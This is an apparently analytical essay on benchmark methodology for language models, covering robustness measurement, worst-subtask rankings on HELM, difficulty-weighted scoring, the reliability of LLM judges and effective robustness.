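A score on a hard tier with a tenth of a benchmark's tasks has a standard error about three times as large as the full benchmark's. That much imprecision may be hard to justify for a score that readers could mostly have predicted.

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that robustness mostly follows from mastering a task, and that researchers may not need to put so much effort into measuring it separately. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions with changes such as paraphrases or stray characters. They counted a model as robust on a question if its output was equivalent in all 24 versions. Across model-dataset pairs, ordinary performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness.

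The datasets range in difficulty from film-review classification to graduate-level science, which makes robustness look more predictable than it is among similar models. On the film reviews, all nine models scored between 95% and 97%, but their robustness ranged from 81% to 94%. On BoolQ, a reading test, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were one point apart in performance, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%. With 100 questions, that 22-point gap in robustness is more than three standard errors. Rewording a question doesn't make the question itself harder, so the result applies only indirectly to difficulty tiers.

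*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing questions lowered scores but left the order of models largely intact. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a single change to the prompts altered the ranking in 63% of cases. These findings can both be true, since a swap between two nearly tied models is enough to alter a ranking.

Separate reporting also makes it easy for developers to choose which condition to highlight after seeing the results. If seven equally good models are tested under eight unrelated conditions, each has a 71% chance of coming first in at least one, and its developer can then advertise that result. Benchmark designers can prevent this by naming the hard tier before anyone runs a model.

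### Ranking models by their weakest subtask

Gilda and Gilda suggest replacing the mean score with the lowest score where a single failure could be serious. They ranked the models on two leaderboards from HELM, Stanford's public collection of language-model tests, by mean score and again by lowest subtask score.

| | HELM Lite | HELM Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 54 | 22 |
| Subtasks | 10 | 5 |
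| ρ between the two rankings | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Models in both top fives | 0 | 4 |
| Largest rank displacement | 21 | 8 |

On HELM Lite, the two rankings have no top-five models in common, although ρ is 0.89. A high ρ is possible even when the top five change completely. With 54 models, if the top five swapped places with the next five, each moving five places, ρ would still be 0.99.

More importantly, a model's weakest subtask may not be a hard condition. On HELM Lite, the weakest subtask is translation, with a top score of 0.26, compared with 0.97 on a science quiz and 0.96 on school mathematics. But the translation score is BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a translation shares with a reference translation, so a good translation in different words scores low. A BLEU of 0.26 does not mean that the model failed on about three-quarters of the translations, as an accuracy of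 0.26 would.

The weakest-subtask ranking on HELM Lite is largely a ranking by translation, because a model's minimum is its BLEU score whenever that score is below its other nine. Many translation researchers report BLEU from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1. On that scale, translation would almost never be the minimum, so the ranking would change even if the models' outputs stayed the same. The mixed scales are a simpler explanation for much of the difference between rankings than variation in the models' capabilities, which is the explanation Gilda and Gilda give.

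The scoring method can affect rankings even when the scales match. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. The similarity between two benchmarks' results was predicted better by whether both used a language model as the judge than by whether both were meant to measure the same concept.

HELM Capabilities comes closer to a real hard condition. Its weakest subtask is Omni-MATH, a set of difficult mathematics problems, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.28 and so falls from fifth place to twelfth. Scores still aren't fully comparable across subtasks, because guessing yields about 25% on GPQA's four-option science questions and almost nothing on Omni-MATH, which has no options. A buyer who needs difficult legal work done also learns little from a weakness in mathematics.

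Converting each subtask score to standard deviations above or below the roster's mean would put the subtasks on a common scale. A model's minimum would then come from the subtask where it is weakest relative to the other models, which is not necessarily the hardest subtask.

Gilda and Gilda describe a family of averages that sort a model's scores and give more or less weight to the low ones. The minimum is at one end of the family and the ordinary mean is in the middle. They ask publishers to declare which average they use. They recommend the minimum where one failure undermines everything else, as when a coherent answer is false, and advise against it for independent abilities, such as performance in English and in Spanish. HELM's subtasks are mostly independent in this way, since poor translation doesn't spoil a correct medical answer.

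The minimum is also subject to a form of the winner's curse, because the lowest of several noisy scores is usually too low. If a model's true success rate is 70% on each of ten subtasks with 200 questions apiece, its lowest score will be about 65% on average. The effect is very small for a model with one clear weakness, so comparing minimums puts a model with even performance at a disadvantage due to chance.

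The lowest score may not carry over to new conditions either. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) trained a classifier five times from different random starting points. Its accuracy on the group of examples where it did worst in familiar data didn't reliably predict its worst-group accuracy once the mix of data sources changed. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) instead measures how evenly a benchmark's subdomains reflect a model's competence. It uses only multiple-choice accuracy, which avoids mixing metrics.

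### Weighting questions by difficulty

Another proposal keeps a single score but gives hard questions more weight. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents this method, originally called RankLLM. It resembles PageRank, the algorithm that ranks a web page highly if highly ranked pages link to it.

1. Remove the questions that every model solves or none does, and give every remaining question and every model a starting score.
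2. Divide each model's competency score equally among the questions it failed. A question's new difficulty is the sum of the shares it receives.
3. Divide each question's difficulty score equally among the models that solved it. A model's new competency is the sum of the shares it receives.
4. In each step, also give every question or model a small equal share, so that the scores settle. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they do.

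Leaving out the small equal shares, the final scores satisfy

competency of m ∝ Σ difficulty(q)/S(q), over the questions q that m solved

difficulty of q ∝ Σ competency(m)/F(m), over the models m that failed q

where S(q) is the number of models that solved q and F(m) is the number of questions that m failed. A question becomes difficult mainly because strong models fail it, and it is worth the most to a model that solves it alone.

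Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five invented models and 100 invented questions: 70 easy, 21 medium and 9 hard. They fixed the correct ranking in advance.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total | EIP score | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 70 | 10 | 5 | 85 | 100.0 | 1 |
| M2 | 70 | 11 | 4 | 85 | 95.5 | 2 |
| M4 | 46 | 15 | 0 | 61 | 59.9 | 3 |
| M5 | 47 | 14 | 0 | 61 | 58.2 | 4 |
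| M3 | 47 | 13 | 0 | 60 | 56.9 | 5 |

Only EIP reproduced the whole ranking. Plain accuracy and the Rasch model, which ranks models by their total scores, both left M1 tied with M2 and M4 tied with M5.

But the "correct" ranking assumes what the test is supposed to show. M1 solves one more hard question than M2 and one fewer medium question, so M1 is better only if hard questions should count for more than medium ones, which is how EIP weights them. The simulation doesn't test whether M1 would do better on new hard questions. Even if M1's true success rate on hard questions were five in nine and M2's four in nine, M2 would come out ahead on about a quarter of new sets of nine hard questions.

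On real data, Zhang and colleagues ranked 30 models on 35,550 questions from six benchmarks. Kendall's τ between EIP and plain accuracy was 0.849, so about 33 of the 435 pairs of models changed order. Most of those pairs had similar scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, overtook GPT-4o because it answered more of the medium and hard questions correctly.

A larger reversal shows the risk of heavy weights. EIP ranks Qwen2-0.5B, a tiny model with 20.2% accuracy, above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which has 30.5%, because Qwen2-0.5B solves 5.5% of hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solves 2.4%. That 5.5% could come mostly from luck, since a third of all the questions come from MMLU-Pro, where most have ten options and a guess is right about one time in ten. Lucky answers can raise an EIP score a lot, because at the average difficulties in the simulation, being the only model to solve a hard question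 is worth about 20 times as much as solving an easy question that three other models also solve.

Zhang and colleagues also asked 20 people which question was harder in each of 70 pairs. EIP's difficulty order matched the majority view in 90% of pairs, while counting how many models failed each question matched it in 63%. This is good evidence that EIP's difficulty scores reflect what people find difficult. It doesn't establish how much more weight a hard question should get than an easy one, and readers who see only the combined score can't undo the weighting.

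### Eight conditions for seven judges

*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* reports a separate score for each of its seven judges of paired answers under eight conditions, each with a 95% interval. Four conditions concern the flaw in the worse answer: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or an omitted qualification. Three test whether the judge stays right when the answers' style, length or order changes. The last tests whether the judge's explanation supports its verdict.

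The rank correlations between conditions range from −0.86 to 0.96. With seven judges, most of these values would be compatible with a wide range of true correlations. Two of the conditions also relate very differently to overall accuracy.

Position robustness requires a judge to be right whichever answer comes first, so, as expected, it ranks judges in nearly the same order as overall accuracy. Only two neighbouring judges swap places (ρ = 0.96, calculated from the published scores). GPT-4o-mini gives the same verdict in both orders for 80.9% of pairs but is right both times for only 61.0%. Position robustness is worth checking, but in these results it adds little to a ranking by accuracy.

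Ranking the judges by how well they spot omissions almost reverses their overall order, with a ρ of about −0.8 against overall accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best judge overall (97%) but the worst on omissions (86%), while GPT-4o-mini is the worst overall (71%) but scores 95% on omissions. Each omission score comes from 523 pairs, so the nine-point gap is much larger than noise would explain.

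The pattern also held when another model rewrote the flawed answers for 200 of the questions. Sonnet again came last on omissions, and GPT-4o-mini tied for first. The judges in between changed places, and ρ between the two omission rankings was only 0.25. The rewritten set had just 50 omission pairs, and the scores spanned only 10 points.

A recurring difference may reflect a bias rather than a skill. Deleting a qualification usually shortens an answer, so a judge that favors longer answers would do well on omissions but would also be misled by padding. The three judges that padding misleads most often, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all score 94% or 95% on omissions. A bias toward longer answers may partly explain these high scores. Testing the judges on pairs with an omission but equal length would show whether it does.

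### Effective robustness

To call hard-condition performance a separate capability, someone has to show that ordinary performance doesn't already account for it. Researchers in image classification worked out a criterion for this in 2020. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared a model that falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on a harder set with one that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still slightly better on the harder images, but it had a much higher starting point. They defined

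effective robustness = hard-condition score − β(ordinary score)

where β is the hard-condition score that ordinary models with the same ordinary score typically get. If β were 68% for a model at 80%, and 79% for one at 90%, the effective robustness of the two models would be +7 and −3 points.

Researchers estimate β by plotting each model's two scores and fitting a straight line. They usually transform the scores first, with the logit (log-odds) or the similar probit function, because a point of accuracy means more near 100%. On the logit scale, going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is a step of 0.75, compared with 0.20 for going from 50% to 55%.

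Taori and colleagues used 78 standard models to fit a line predicting accuracy on a different test set from ordinary accuracy, and then examined 204 models. On a new version of the ImageNet test set, ordinary accuracy predicted the new accuracy almost perfectly. The most notable strong models were only 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points above the line, and all of them had trained on far more data than usual.

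A model above the line is not necessarily the better choice. Models trained to resist deliberate image manipulation were on average 6.7 points above the line on difficult video frames. But for one common architecture, robustness training lowered the score on those frames by an average of 8.5 points because it reduced ordinary accuracy so much. The hard-tier score itself is the better guide for a buyer with hard tasks. Effective robustness, the distance above the line, is useful for deciding whether that score reflects something besides general ability.

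The criterion works only if the line fits. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated thousands of models and found excellent fits for many changes of test data, with R² above 0.99 for several. They found no useful line for tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, where models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) adds that the relation can stay curved on probit axes when models can rely on misleading cues in the data.

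The way hard tasks are chosen can also bend the line. ImageNet-A contains only images that the ResNet-50 model got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 score near chance on it, and scores rise steeply above that level. Fitting a single straight line to such a hard tier would produce false gaps on both sides of the bend.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied similar trends in language models, using loss, a measure of prediction error, instead of accuracy. They found that the trend depended mainly on the pretraining data, while model size and architecture made little difference. If this also holds for accuracy, a model's distance from a line fitted to models from different companies may reflect its pretraining data more than its skill at hard tasks.

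### Does the distance recur?

A model can be above the line by luck, so its distance from the line is only informative if it recurs on fresh tasks. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) tests this by taking each model's scores on two unfamiliar test sets, removing the part that its ordinary score predicts, and correlating what is left. If the distances were pure luck, the expected correlation would be zero.

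The published scores of *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* allow a small version of this test. The seven judges were scored on JudgeBench and JudgeBench-Pro, which adds text that exploits judges' biases. Both contain knowledge and reasoning questions, so a separate line can be fitted for each subject on the logit scale. The distances are in percentage points.

| Judge | Knowledge: ordinary | Adversarial | Distance | Reasoning: ordinary | Adversarial | Distance |
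|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8% | 67.1% | −2 | 93.5% | 93.9% | +6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.8% | 56.8% | +2 | 74.5% | 39.1% | −8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.6% | 63.2% | +11 | 92.0% | 78.0% | −6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.1% | 29.7% | −14 | 70.4% | 23.6% | −17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.5% | 32.1% | +6 | 54.6% | 38.2% | +16 |
| GPT-4o | 60.7% | 22.9% | −3 | 62.8% | 22.4% | −9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 26.3% | +1 | 52.0% | 28.7% | +8 |

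Gemini 2.5 Flash has the largest positive distance from the line on knowledge questions but falls below it on reasoning, so the knowledge results alone would overstate its robustness. Claude Haiku 4.5 is furthest below the line in both subjects. The correlation between the two sets of distances (on the logit scale) is 0.40 with Haiku included and about zero without it.

There is some evidence that Haiku has a specific weakness, and little evidence about the other judges. A line fitted to seven judges is uncertain, and the added text is of the same kind in both subjects. A different adversarial test would better test whether Haiku is generally easy to mislead.

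### Why the raw drop misleads

The simplest measure of robustness is the drop from the ordinary score to the hard one, which the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) lists among the standard metrics. Its main fault is that weak models' scores have less room to drop. The share of pairs that GPT-4o-mini judges correctly in both answer orders falls from 35.7% on JudgeBench to 7.5% on JudgeBench-Pro, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's share falls from 68.3% to 34.5%. GPT-4o-mini has the smaller drop, 28.2 points against 33.8, but its score could not have dropped by more than 35.7 points.

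The seven judges' scores drop by 15 to 51 points, but their order is the same on both tests, so a large drop does not necessarily mean a change in rank. GPT-4o-mini has the third-smallest drop, which would make it the third most robust judge by that measure, but it ranks last on both tests.

An unchanged drop can also hide higher scores on the harder texts. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) tested models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting. In three model families, larger models generally outscored smaller ones by about as much on altered texts as on the originals, so their drops were similar.

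Dividing the hard score by the ordinary score has the opposite fault of favouring strong models. Suppose hard conditions double every model's error rate. A model at 60% falls to 20% and keeps a third of its score, while a model at 95% falls to 90% and keeps about 95% of its score. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, reports a ratio of this kind under mild, medium and strong disturbances. The ratio is riskier for ranking models with different ordinary scores than for finding one model's weak points, where it is useful. It shows, for example, that UniVLA keeps only 39.5% of its performance when something disturbs its vision.

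The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) followed image models through training and found that robustness rose almost in step with training when measured as the ratio (r = 0.978), but fell when measured as distance from a fitted line (correlations between −0.56 and −0.85). Later models did better on unfamiliar images, but by less than the line predicted from their gains on familiar ones. The line was fitted to only 24 models, with ordinary accuracies between 82.5% and 89.3%, so the negative correlations are rough, although every usable fit gave the same sign.

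### A reporting format

A table of a few rows can give readers the information they need to interpret a hard-tier ranking. CRM-Agent-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, publishes enough to fill in most of those rows.

| What to report | Entry for CRM-Agent-Bench |
|---|---|
| How the designers set the tiers | Task writers' own labels, hidden from the agents and the grader |
| Number of tasks | 148 hard, 407 easy or medium |
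| Hard tasks that every system solves, or none does | Not published |
| Hard-tier scores with 95% intervals | Claude Sonnet 5: 79% (72–85%); GPT-5.6 Sol: 74% (67–81%) |
| Scores on the remaining tasks | Claude Sonnet 5: 82% (78–85%); GPT-5.6 Sol: 84% (80–87%) |
| ρ between the hard tier and the remaining tasks | 0.76 for all sixteen systems, 0.44 for the top twelve |
| Noise baseline for the top twelve | Correlation of pass counts: 0.46 for the hard tier, about 0.17 expected for 148 random tasks |

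The row on how the designers set the tiers should state when they set them and whether they used any of the ranked models' answers to do so. If they did, they should also report each model's score on a tier chosen without using that model's answers. The correlation needs to be calculated for at least two groups of models, one of them limited to the strongest.

When two models have close scores, designers should also report how many hard tasks each one solves that the other fails. If designers published every model's result on every task, readers could calculate these counts themselves, along with the number of degenerate tasks and the correlation for their own shortlist of models.

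Designers who want to present the hard tier as a separate capability should also split both the hard and the easier tasks into random halves. They can then fit a line in each half and publish every model's distance from both lines. If a model is above the line in one half and below it in the other, the results don't support calling it unusually good at hard tasks.
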